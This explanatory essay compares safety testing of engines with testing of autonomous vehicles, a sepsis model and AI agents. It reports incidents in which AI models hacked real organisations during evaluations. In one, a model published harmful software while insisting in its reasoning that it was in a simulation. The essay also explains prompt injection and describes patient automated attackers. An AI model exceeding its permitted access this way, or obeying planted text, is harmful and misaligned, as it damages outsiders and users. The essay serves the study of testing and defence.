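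The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in such cases, because false alarms could make the car brake violently and needlessly. If braking within preset limits could no longer prevent a crash after that second, the software sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently, and the operator had to do any harder braking. The car hit the woman at 39 mph. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that immediate braking at the software's limit, about 0.7 g, would have cut this to about 23 mph, assuming the car could reach that limit as quickly as Uber's later software allowed.

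Uber knew that people crossed roads away from crosswalks, but it had not prepared its software for them. Its training course for operators used motorised dummies to imitate such pedestrians, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met real ones while the software was driving. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. In October 2017, five months before the crash, Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, published a safety report with examples of the "reasonably foreseeable scenarios" it tested (Waymo, 2017). Number 33 was a pedestrian in the road away from a crosswalk.

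A test was also feasible. After the crash, Thatcham Research, a British car-safety laboratory, recreated it on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard Volvo of the same model, using its factory-fitted emergency braking, either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it. Uber had switched that braking system off whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. When Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, the simulated car began to brake more than four seconds before impact would have occurred and stopped in time.

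However, the old software might have passed a test with a dummy walking alone at an even pace, because it could predict that somebody would cross if it steadily recognised them as a pedestrian. The bicycle probably made that recognition harder. Testers would have needed varied cases, such as people pushing bicycles, prams and shopping trolleys.

Rolls-Royce broke its Hyfil blades on a test stand, whereas Uber was testing an unfinished system on a public road, and the woman who died had not agreed to take part. Uber had also cut the crew of each car from two people to one in the autumn of 2017, so the only protection was a single employee, who was distracted.

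### What the car did after a collision

On 2 October 2023, an empty driverless taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove on with her trapped underneath. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one from a law firm and one from an engineering consultancy.

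A human driver hit the woman first, at 21.7 mph, and knocked her into the taxi's lane. The taxi could have avoided her by braking as soon as she entered the lane, but it reacted about half a second too late and struck her at 18.6 mph. A front wheel ran over her, and the taxi stopped within two seconds. It set off again about a twentieth of a second later because the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and Cruise had designed it to pull out of traffic after one. The taxi dragged the woman about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph, before the software detected a slipping wheel and stopped the car, which might otherwise have gone on for 100 feet.

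The hazard was that a driverless car would hit somebody, lose track of them and move again. A tester would not have needed to predict the first car to test for that, although the whole chain of events was unusual and Cruise staff called the scenario "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". In September 2017 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American regulator of vehicle safety, had listed behaviour after a crash among twelve safety elements for developers to address, as the NTSB noted in its Tempe report.

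This evidence is weaker than the evidence against Uber. The guidance was general, and the industry regarded pulling over as safe. In 2017, Waymo mentioned pulling over as one possible response to problems that included a collision. Still, a person whom a car has just hit is quite likely to be near or under it, and an engineer who worked through what happens after a collision should have thought of that fairly soon.

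Cruise was also under pressure to get its cars out of the way, because they had repeatedly stopped in the street and blocked traffic and emergency crews, and the city had criticised the company for it. Koopman suggests this pressure may have influenced the design. If so, Cruise reduced one hazard by making another worse, as Rolls-Royce did with the reinforced Hyfil blades.

A track test with a dummy lying in front of the car could have checked whether the car stayed still after hitting it. Koopman does not say whether Cruise had run one. Such a test would probably have exposed the problem, because Cruise wrote in its recall notice for 950 vehicles, quoted by NHTSA, that the fault could occur after a collision with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground". But a single test might have missed the fault. The wrong diagnosis depended partly on where the woman was, since the car's body hid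 much of her from its laser sensors, and an error in the map helped set the car moving.

Nobody in the car could intervene, and the remote staff in Arizona connected only after it had begun to pull over. Koopman argues that the car should have waited briefly for them. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because, according to Cruise, the company had not disclosed the dragging when the two met the morning after the crash. That omission made the accident harder to learn from, and aviation relies on manufacturers to report that kind of detail so that it can learn from failures.

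### School buses, a hazard on the list

Waymo's 2017 list of examples also included school buses, at number 37, which the Los Angeles Times (2017) mentioned in its report. In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis began driving past such buses.

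NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, explains how this happened. The taxis correctly slowed or stopped for the bus but set off again too early. A long-standing feature kept them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. In mid-September Waymo widely deployed new software that changed how the taxis predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software could determine that a taxi waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way and should move.

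Waymo had therefore identified the hazard, and the problem arose when it changed a different part of the system. CFM took a similar risk when it modified the Kegworth fan blade without a full retest. According to its 2017 report, Waymo tested every software update in simulation, on a closed course and on public roads. The recall report does not say which school-bus tests the new release had passed.

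The faulty software could have passed a test that ended once the taxi had stopped. A school-bus test would have to continue until the bus retracted its stop arm, just as the flock test for engines continues long after the birds go in. Waymo could have run such a test in simulation, so neither cost nor danger was much of an obstacle.

Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault, and no collisions. The school district in Austin, Texas, had by then documented 19 illegal passes, according to Michigan Public (2025). The district told NHTSA that five had happened in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025)). Waymo replied that its cars now did better than human drivers in these situations.

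NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo taxi that passed a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026 for a different reason. The taxi stopped and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the taxi drove on while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. A test of the software alone might have counted the request for help as a success. Waymo would have had to test the remote staff together with the car to catch this failure.

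In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the 2025 fix had worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles, nearly three-quarters of those Waymo owns, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo completed the fix. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026, and NHTSA has not yet reached a conclusion.

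The fix may have worked better than this suggests. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before Waymo finished replacing it, but reports may have accumulated for most of a year afterwards. Even if the fix cut the rate of incidents by two-thirds, most incidents could still have happened after it. To judge the fix, NHTSA needs to know how often the taxis met stopped school buses in each period. The people at risk were schoolchildren, whose parents had no say in when Waymo updated its software.

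### A model that did worse in a new hospital

The Epic Sepsis Model had a different kind of foreseeable weakness. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment matters. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, offered hospitals a model that repeatedly scored each patient's risk of sepsis. Epic developed it using data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and hundreds of hospitals later used it.

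Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, checked the model against records of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7 per cent.

The main measure was the probability that the model would give a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but in Michigan the figure was 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model missed 67 per cent of sepsis cases and raised alerts in 18 per cent of all stays. Only about one in eight patients with an alert had sepsis.

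Statisticians had warned of this danger well before the Michigan study. The TRIPOD reporting guidelines, published in 2015, strongly recommend that developers evaluate a medical prediction model on patients other than those used to build it, because models often do worse on new patients. Hospitals differ in their patients, in how they record data and in when doctors order tests. Epic had tested its model, but apparently in conditions that suited it better than those in Michigan.

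Wong and colleagues exposed the weakness using records that the hospital already held, so no patient's care depended on the result. Any hospital with enough past cases could have run the same test before switching the alerts on.

The model's harm is difficult to measure because doctors were also looking for sepsis themselves. Its benefit seems to have been small. Of the 2,552 cases, it flagged only 183 in which the patient had not received antibiotics promptly. Its many false alerts took up staff time and could have taught staff to ignore the true ones. These figures describe the original model. According to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* (2022), Epic has since changed the model and now recommends that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it.

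### When the test itself was dangerous

In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' computers during tests of their hacking ability. In a common form of this test, the model must find information hidden on a fictional target. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three such cases in July. In September, its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* added a fourth, from January 2026, which Anthropic's first search had missed. In all four cases, the instructions said the model had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open.

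Other companies had similar incidents. CNN reported that a Meta model hacked another company during testing (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026), and The Indian Express reported that Google's model hacked three companies (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026).

Testers could have foreseen that the barrier between a test and the outside world might be faulty. More than a year before the earliest of Anthropic's four incidents, OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) described a model whose hacking exercise failed to start properly. The model found a mistake in how the test machinery was configured and used it to get the answer another way. A tester can also check for an open connection by trying to reach an outside address before the model starts. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if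 the isolation had worked as intended.

Isolating a model during tests does not remove all the risk. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that had deliberately given it access. Testers therefore need to know how a model behaves once it can reach real systems.

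In July, Anthropic thought that its models had attacked real targets because they believed everything was simulated. By September, it had concluded that they had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and pursued the task recklessly. In the worst case, Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 real systems installed, while repeatedly stating in its written reasoning that it was in a simulation. Researchers then re-ran the model from points partway through the incident, with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model largely carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

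It is harder to say whether Anthropic could have foreseen this behaviour. It had reported milder forms of bias and recklessness in other models, including Claude Mythos Preview, but it announced that model in April 2026, too late to serve as a warning for the January incident. Its tests before release "did not anticipate" the incidents. In particular, it had never run a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of being simulated and real and could not be solved without leaving the permitted systems.

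Anthropic has since built such an exercise, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs and two newer models did so in roughly 30 per cent. At a rate of 80 per cent, the chance of seeing no harmful action in five runs is 0.2 to the fifth power, or about one in 3,000, so even a very small test of this kind would have given a clear warning. However, Anthropic designed the exercise after studying the incident. A tester working beforehand could have foreseen the general hazard, but less easily this particular combination of circumstances, and would probably have designed a less targeted test.

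The victims were outside organisations that did not know about the test. A bird-ingestion test may destroy the engine, but the people nearby are behind a wall that the engine cannot get through. A hacking test can harm outsiders if its barrier fails, so the testers have to treat the barrier as part of the hazard and check it separately.

### A result that experts did not expect

The best-documented AI failure that nobody could reasonably have foreseen comes from a laboratory. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples whose answers contained security flaws without mentioning them. When later asked a set of questions unrelated to code, the model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, including some claiming that AI should enslave humans.

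*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts surveyed before the emergent misalignment result was published found it highly unexpected. The timing of the survey matters because people may claim afterwards that they did not foresee a problem in order to excuse themselves. The experiment did not expose the public to the effect, but a company could have run into it by accident, since companies routinely give models extra training for narrow tasks.

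No developer could have written a test for this specific hazard in 2024, but one could have found the problem by asking the retrained model a broad range of questions, including many unrelated to the new training. The blade-release test for engines gives the same kind of protection against causes nobody predicted.

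## What would a bird-strike test for an AI system look like?

An AI agent is a model that acts for its user through other software, for example by browsing websites, answering email or buying things. Anyone can publish a web page or send an email, so an agent will eventually read text that someone wrote to misdirect it. The text might contain an instruction to forward the user's messages to a stranger, and the agent might obey as if the user had asked. Developers call this prompt injection. According to OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025), it has become a concern because AI tools can now access data and take actions in a user's other apps. The attack can work because a language model receives the user's request and the page as one stream of text, and nothing in that stream reliably separates instructions from content the model is only meant to read.

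Hostile text is a reasonable counterpart to birds. Developers know about it before release, and an agent on the open web cannot avoid it. Testers can also expose an agent to as much of it as they like without hurting anyone, if they isolate the test properly.

### Conditions and hazards

The developer first has to state the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work. Suppose the system is an agent that works in English and Spanish, reads any public web page and one connected mailbox, can send email and spend up to £100 at a time, and keeps working while the user is away. Each of those choices changes what a tester has to try.

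The domain has to include pages and messages that strangers have tampered with, just as an engine's domain includes skies with birds. Limiting the agent to well-known sites would only partly help, because those sites also display reviews, comments and adverts that outsiders write.

Testers can then list the hazards by going through the agent's powers one at a time and asking what an attacker could do with each. Anthropic lists visiting addresses, filling in forms, clicking buttons and downloading files among the actions that attackers could exploit in a browser agent. Incident records add cases that this kind of analysis tends to miss. In Austin, for example, a Waymo taxi passed a school bus after a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer. This case is useful because many agents also ask a person to approve risky steps.

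The tester then ranks the hazards by how bad they are and how often they could arise, and sets a requirement for each. The table below shows a possible result for this imaginary agent. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from any standard.

| What the agent might do if it obeys | Severity | Exposure | Most failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the user a false summary | Usually low | Every page it reads | 1 hostile page in 100 |
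| Buy something the user did not want | Moderate, up to the spending limit | Shopping tasks | 1 in 1,000 |
| Send private email to a stranger | High, and impossible to undo | Any task while the mailbox is connected | 1 in 10,000 |
| Send the hostile text to the user's contacts | Very high, because it could spread | Any task while the mailbox is connected | 1 in 100,000 |

Exposure matters because a low failure rate can still hurt a lot of people. If a million users each have the agent read 50 pages a day, and one page in 100,000 is hostile, the agents read 500 hostile pages a day. At a failure rate of 1 per cent, attackers succeed five times a day. The share of hostile pages is the least certain of these numbers, because attackers will produce more hostile pages if the attacks are profitable, whereas birds do not become more common when engines are vulnerable to them.

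### Fixing the pass criterion

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that a public authority set the acceptable probability of failure, and the range of inputs to which it applies, before the developer runs any tests. The idea comes from aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours. Levy and Perl want to separate the value judgement of how much risk to accept from the measurement of how much risk a system poses. This seems right, since a developer who has already seen the results will be tempted to find them acceptable.

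The criterion also has to cover usefulness. An agent that refused to open any email would never obey a hostile one, so the test needs plenty of harmless pages and a minimum share of tasks the agent must complete. To combine security with usefulness, the test could follow the engine rules, which require continued thrust after a flock but only a safe shutdown after one large bird. When an attack is common and clumsy, the agent should ignore the hostile text and finish the job. When an attack is rarer and more skilful, it could be enough for the agent to stop, tell the user, and leave nothing that the user cannot undo.

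### Testing the whole system

Developers surround the model in an AI product with standing instructions, filters that look for hostile text, limits on what it can do and requests for the user's approval. According to figures that Anthropic published in May 2026, as reported by VentureBeat, attacks on a browser agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 31.5 per cent of attempts without added safeguards and on 0.5 per cent with them. The lower figure is the fairer measure of Anthropic's own product, but it would mislead a business that built its own agent on the same model without those safeguards.

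The table gives the main results that developers published in 2026. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from another report by VentureBeat, and those for Claude Opus 5 come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The GPT-5.6 Sol figure comes from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Gray Swan is an outside security firm that runs its own test.

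| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, one attempt | 17.8% without safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, by the 200th attempt | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser, per attempt | 31.5% without safeguards, 0.5% with them |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's test, after 15 attempts | 5.5% |
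| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's test, after 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Attacks typed straight into the chat | About 0.05% |

Newer models have continued the trend. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt-injection test it included. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol.

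These figures are a poor basis for ranking the companies, because the companies tested differently. For an earlier model, GPT-5.5, OpenAI tested only one route into the system, using attacks it already knew, and reported a score in which higher was better. Anthropic reported results for several routes and, in some tests, let the attacker try repeatedly.

A result also applies only to the version that the developer tested. Aviation has a workable rule for this in DO-330, its standard for the software tools that engineers use during certification. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) explains the rule, which always puts the burden of proof on the person who wants to keep the approval. If nothing has changed, the old approval carries over. If only the tool's surroundings have changed, the applicant has to show that the new surroundings are equivalent. If the tool itself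 has changed, the applicant has to work out which parts of the old evidence still hold and then qualify the tool again.

Under a rule like this, Waymo would have had to show that its new prediction software did not affect how the taxis behaved around school buses. The rule would be harder to apply to the email agent, because a company that builds an agent often rents the model from another company. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the supplier may update the model without notice. The company building the agent would need either a contract that freezes the version or a set of tests it can rerun whenever the model changes.

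### How many clean trials are enough?

The rule of thumb used earlier for Hyfil's 17,000 hours comes from a short calculation. Suppose the agent fails each trial with probability *p*, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of *p* at which such a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

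Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.00. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

After 300 clean trials, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. At the same confidence level, showing that the agent meets the limit of 1 in 10,000 for leaking private email would take 30,000 clean trials, and showing a rate below one in a billion would take about three billion. At one trial a second, three billion trials would take 95 years. A developer could finish in five weeks by running a thousand copies of the agent at once, which no engine maker can do, but even at a cent a trial the testing would cost $30 million.

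Requiring a perfect score often rejects good systems. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5 per cent, half the limit, would complete 300 trials without a failure only 22 per cent of the time. A tester can allow one failure and run more trials. The upper limit on the failure rate after one failure in *n* trials is about 4.7 ÷ *n*, so it takes roughly 470 trials to show the same 1 per cent limit, and the same agent would then pass about 32 per cent of the time. Allowing more failures in a longer test improves its chances further.

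The tester has to choose the number of trials and permitted failures in advance. An agent that fails 1 per cent of the time has about one chance in 20 of passing 300 trials without a failure. A developer who repeated the test with fresh trials until the agent passed would have a better than even chance of succeeding within 14 attempts.

By the same rule, Opus 5's clean record in 129 browser scenarios is compatible with attacks succeeding in up to 2.3 per cent of such scenarios. Running each scenario many times would not lower this limit much, because it depends on the number of different scenarios. Likewise, if a tester wrote 30 attacks and made ten lightly reworded copies of each, the 300 trials would give little more information than 30, and the limit would be closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent.

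### Why the numbers mislead when somebody is attacking

The calculation assumes that the trials resemble what the agent will meet in use. An agent tested on 300 hostile web pages in English might do much worse on email in Spanish, and the 1 per cent limit would not apply there.

A bigger difficulty is that attackers, unlike geese, choose what to send. If a message fails, they can change it and try again, and they can share whatever works. If each try had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who made 100 tries would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that a success rate of 1 per cent still represented "meaningful risk".

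Attackers succeeded against Opus 4.6 in 17.8 per cent of cases on the first attempt and in 78.6 per cent within 200 attempts. If every attempt had independently had a 17.8 per cent chance of success, they would have succeeded in 95 per cent of cases within 15 attempts and in practically all of them within 200. The attempts were therefore not independent, probably because attacks worked easily in some scenarios and never in others. A developer cannot predict what a patient attacker will achieve from the first-attempt rate, even with this formula, and can find out only by testing the system with repeated attempts.

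Developers have started to automate the patient attacker. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red, which sends an attack, observes the response and tries again. This is a much better test than a fixed list of attacks, which a developer can end up fitting its model to. But OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train its products, and the 0.05 per cent in the table is GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate against attacks that GPT-Red wrote. The rate may be so low partly because the model has learned to resist this particular attacker. Attacks succeeded more often when they reached the model through tools and outside content, which is the route that matters for the email agent. A tester would want an attacker that the developer had not trained against, preferably one that somebody else had built.

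### Why hard cases do not cover easy ones

Engineers can rank bird strikes by the stress they cause in the blade, but nobody has a comparable measure for hostile text, and the published results suggest that there may be no single scale.

Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment, but more than a sixth of first attempts succeeded in a graphical one. Claude Mythos 5 got the best score yet recorded on Gray Swan's test, according to Anthropic, but it scored between two older models on coding and computer-use safety tests. Researchers quoted in Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reviewed the same evidence and judged that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection. Both descriptions could be accurate, depending on which tests are considered. Claude Opus 5.5 did well against hidden instructions, but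 in agent tests without its production safeguards it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in Anthropic's comparison.

An engine that survived a 4 lb bird would not fail because the next bird had its wings folded, but a language model's behaviour can change with trivial differences in its input. Levy and Perl cite research in which leading models switched between refusing harmful requests and complying with them 5 to 20 per cent of the time after small changes in wording or layout.

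So a tester has to sample each kind of situation separately, rather than test only the worst case. Four powers, two languages and five types of page make 40 combinations, and 300 trials of each comes to 12,000, which is practical for software. But if the agent's failure rate were exactly 1 per cent in all 40 combinations, it would still pass in about two of them by luck. The tester also has to guess which differences matter when choosing the combinations, and could easily leave out something like the bicycle in Tempe.

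### Assuming that the attack works

The blade-release test avoids some of these problems because it does not depend on what broke the blade. A tester could copy it for the email agent by replacing the model with a simple program that obeys every hostile instruction it reads, and checking how much damage the program can do.

Ordinary software outside the model limits the damage. It might let the agent write only to people the user has written to before, hold every purchase for approval, and stop the agent from sending dozens of messages at once. If those limits hold even when an attacker fully controls the agent, the attacker's skill no longer matters much for the hazards the limits cover. Testers can check such limits far more thoroughly than they can check a language model.

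But the limits make the agent less useful and leave gaps. An agent that can write to the user's colleagues can still send one of them something private. Asking the user to approve each step helps only if the user reads the requests, and a person who has approved 50 harmless ones may not look closely at the next. The Austin school-bus case shows why the test should include real people and measure how often they approve steps they should reject.

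### What aviation and road-vehicle bodies have done

Aviation authorities have worked on AI for several years, mostly for systems much smaller than a language model. EASA's guidance so far is a concept paper on machine learning that assists or works alongside people. To follow it, an applicant has to show that the test data cover the whole operational design domain, with no safety gaps inside its boundaries. In 2025 EASA published a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, for guidance on showing that aviation AI is trustworthy, which was still a proposal as of mid-2026.

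Two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE in the United States, are jointly writing the first dedicated aviation standard for machine learning. EUROCAE's version will be called ED-324. Zietsman wrote in June 2026 that it was in development, with a target of December. Ordinary aviation software must be traceable: every line of code must correspond to a written requirement, and every requirement to a test. Nobody can trace a neural network this way, because its behaviour comes from training data rather than written code. ED-324 therefore focuses instead on coverage of the operating conditions, records of where the data and the model came from, and statistical limits on performance.

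Aviation grades software from level A, where a failure could cause a catastrophic accident, down to level E. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have so far fitted machine learning into the conventional process only up to level C, for a few uses such as recognising runway signs. Above level C, the standard verification methods are not enough.

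The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 addresses a problem closer to the email agent's. It covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system is not good enough for the situation. Uber's crash in Tempe was largely of this kind, since the sensors worked and the software ran as programmed. ISO published the standard in 2022, so developers have had it for several years, unlike ED-324. In 2024 ISO published a separate specification, ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles.

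ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are safe and whether the developer knows about them. Developers address the known unsafe scenarios by changing the design or restricting where the system may operate. They look for unknown ones by testing widely and monitoring the system in use, until they can argue that few enough remain. For the email agent, the known unsafe scenarios would be the attacks already on record, and an automated attacker would be one way to search for others. Developers cannot learn from the standard how many remain. The standard also suits road traffic better than deliberate attacks, because attackers search for unknown unsafe scenarios too and keep what they find to themselves.

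### Coverage, certificates and safety nets

EASA wants complete coverage but has not said how an applicant should demonstrate it. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) offer a method and try it on VerticalCAS, an experimental system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. They divide each variable into ranges, or bins, and require at least one test in every combination of bins. Relative altitude has 100 bins, each aircraft's vertical speed has 32, and the time until the aircraft are closest has 60. Those four variables alone give just over 6 million combinations.

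The method then removes combinations that cannot occur or cannot be dangerous. When two aircraft are seconds from passing, for example, they can collide only if their altitudes are close, so the method discards most of the altitude bins. This cut the number of combinations by about 60 per cent without losing any that were safety-relevant. The method also lists the combinations that nobody has tested yet, which an engineer can turn into new tests.

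Stefani and colleagues call coverage a prerequisite for correct behaviour, not a guarantee of it. One test in a bin shows only that the system got one case right. The method also needs variables that run along a scale, like altitude or brightness, and hostile text doesn't have them. Even if a tester described each email with just 30 yes-or-no features, they would have about a billion combinations, and no laws of motion to rule most of them out. For the email agent, coverage can mean only that the tester has tried every broad category, which is worth doing but falls far short of what EASA means by coverage.

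Levy and Perl's certificate relies on a statistical method called RoMA, which needs no access to a model's internals. The tester takes one input, makes many slightly altered copies, and records how close the system comes to a wrong answer on each. If these scores follow a bell curve, or can be converted to one, the tester can estimate how often the system would go wrong, even if it never did in the test. An extended version repeats this for many inputs of one type and averages the results.

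RoMA came within 1 per cent of the exact answer on small collision-avoidance networks with about 300 artificial neurons, and it took under 16 minutes rather than hours. That is a good result, but it depends on assuming a bell curve, and Levy and Perl acknowledge that this assumption doesn't always hold. The estimate is most sensitive to the assumption when failures are very rare and the tester is extrapolating far beyond anything observed, which is also the case that matters most.

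The margin of error for the average comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula that doesn't take into account how rare failures are. It takes about 15,000 samples to be 95 per cent confident that the true average is no more than one percentage point above the estimate. Reducing that margin to one in a billion would take more than a billion billion samples. The certificate is therefore better suited to limits like 1 per cent than to aviation's usual targets. It is also designed to cover random accidents, not attacks, so it could help to certify an automatic brake but would not cover the email agent's main hazard.

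Christensen and colleagues take a different approach and correct the system's mistakes while it runs. Engineers already have a complete table of the right advice for a collision-avoidance system, but it is too large for an aircraft's computers. A neural network can store nearly the same information in much less space, though with some errors. The researchers compared the network's answer with the table at every point and put the errors into a small list. In flight, the system checks this list first and uses the network only if the situation is not on it.

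In the best designs, the network was right on at least 97 per cent of the table, and the list covered the rest. The combined system was almost a thousand times smaller than the original table for horizontal manoeuvres and more than ten times smaller for vertical ones. It gives the right advice at every point on the grid, but the check does not guarantee this between points. The real systems also have tables up to 10,000 times larger than these simplified versions.

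This safety net works because somebody had already written down the right answer for every situation. Nobody has a table of correct replies to every possible email, so the nearest equivalent for the agent is a list of things it must never do, enforced by outside software. That software can block a forbidden action even when nobody has specified the right one.

### Putting the evidence together

A developer who had done all this would have results from different kinds of test, each with its own gaps. Industries such as nuclear power and rail gather such results into a safety case, a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Lee and colleagues say a safety case usually consists of claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two.

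For the email agent, one claim might be that hostile text causes the agent to send private email to a stranger no more than once in 10,000 encounters. The evidence would be 30,000 clean trials. The argument would need reasons to believe that those trials resemble real attacks and that the result still holds after the latest update. Writing the argument down is useful mainly because it lets a reviewer find the weak points. Here the reviewer would first question whether the trials resemble real attacks, and would probably ask for the results of the test in which the model obeyed everything.

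Lee and colleagues argue that the traditional safety case is hard to apply to AI. Engineers design a reactor to a specification and can work out how it might fail, whereas developers discover much of what a model can do only after training it. Developers also often have no agreed right answer to score a system against, so they argue that it is no worse than whatever it replaces. That argument can be fair, but it is weaker than showing that the system meets a fixed limit, particularly if nobody tested what it replaces.

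### Does high-reliability engineering transfer at all?

Some researchers doubt that this approach can work for the most capable systems. Steven Byrnes, who was a physicist at an engineering firm before he turned to AI safety in 2021, argues this in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do more or less anything a capable person can.) Byrnes was replying to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had criticised AI safety researchers for rejecting other engineering fields' safety practices and had called for detailed specifications, perhaps hundreds of pages long.

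As Byrnes describes it, engineers who build things that must not fail know exactly what each one should do and in which conditions. They understand how it works in enough detail to predict that it will succeed. They design tests to produce many measurements, because comparing these with their predictions helps them find what they have missed much better than a pass alone would.

Byrnes then imagines an AGI that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did. In 1994, nobody could have written a specification for running a cloud-computing business, because Bezos and his employees had not yet invented it. The AGI would be valuable because it could do things nobody had thought of, so nobody could specify in advance what it should do on a given day.

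Byrnes does not conclude that the engineering practices are unnecessary. Some of his former colleagues built an instrument for a spacecraft that flew into the sun's outer atmosphere. They could test it against heat and radiation on the ground, but it had to work the first time it got there. Byrnes thinks the first AGIs able to seize power irreversibly will be in the same position, and that developers will need to understand them as deeply as his colleagues understood the instrument. He says he doesn't know how developers could gain that understanding.

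Byrnes rejects the objection that developers need to specify only what the system must not do, because a capable AGI would find loopholes in any list of prohibitions, however long. If developers could make it respect the spirit of the list, a single line telling it not to do bad things would work as well as 300 pages. He also rejects the objection that developers can improve AI by trial and error as it gradually becomes more capable, because no safe test resembles a world in which millions of AGIs are inventing new technologies. If you feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, he writes, testing a series of slightly larger bombs would not help.

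One reader of his essay pointed out that AI companies already write long specifications for their chatbots and extend them as the models improve. Another argued for very high reliability on narrow tasks, such as making a single response from a model resist certain attacks 99.99 per cent of the time. Byrnes compared this to a car engineered for a warm, dry indoor track, which might fail completely in cold rain. In his terms, language models can be reliable in familiar conditions without being robust when conditions change.

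A third reader suggested redundancy. A data centre would run many copies of an AI, and if 99.9 per cent of them behaved well, they could keep the rest in check. This would work if the copies failed independently, but copies of one model share the same weaknesses, so a message that misleads one may well mislead most of them. The FAA's early estimates for twin-engine aircraft were flawed in the same way, because they treated engine failures as independent.

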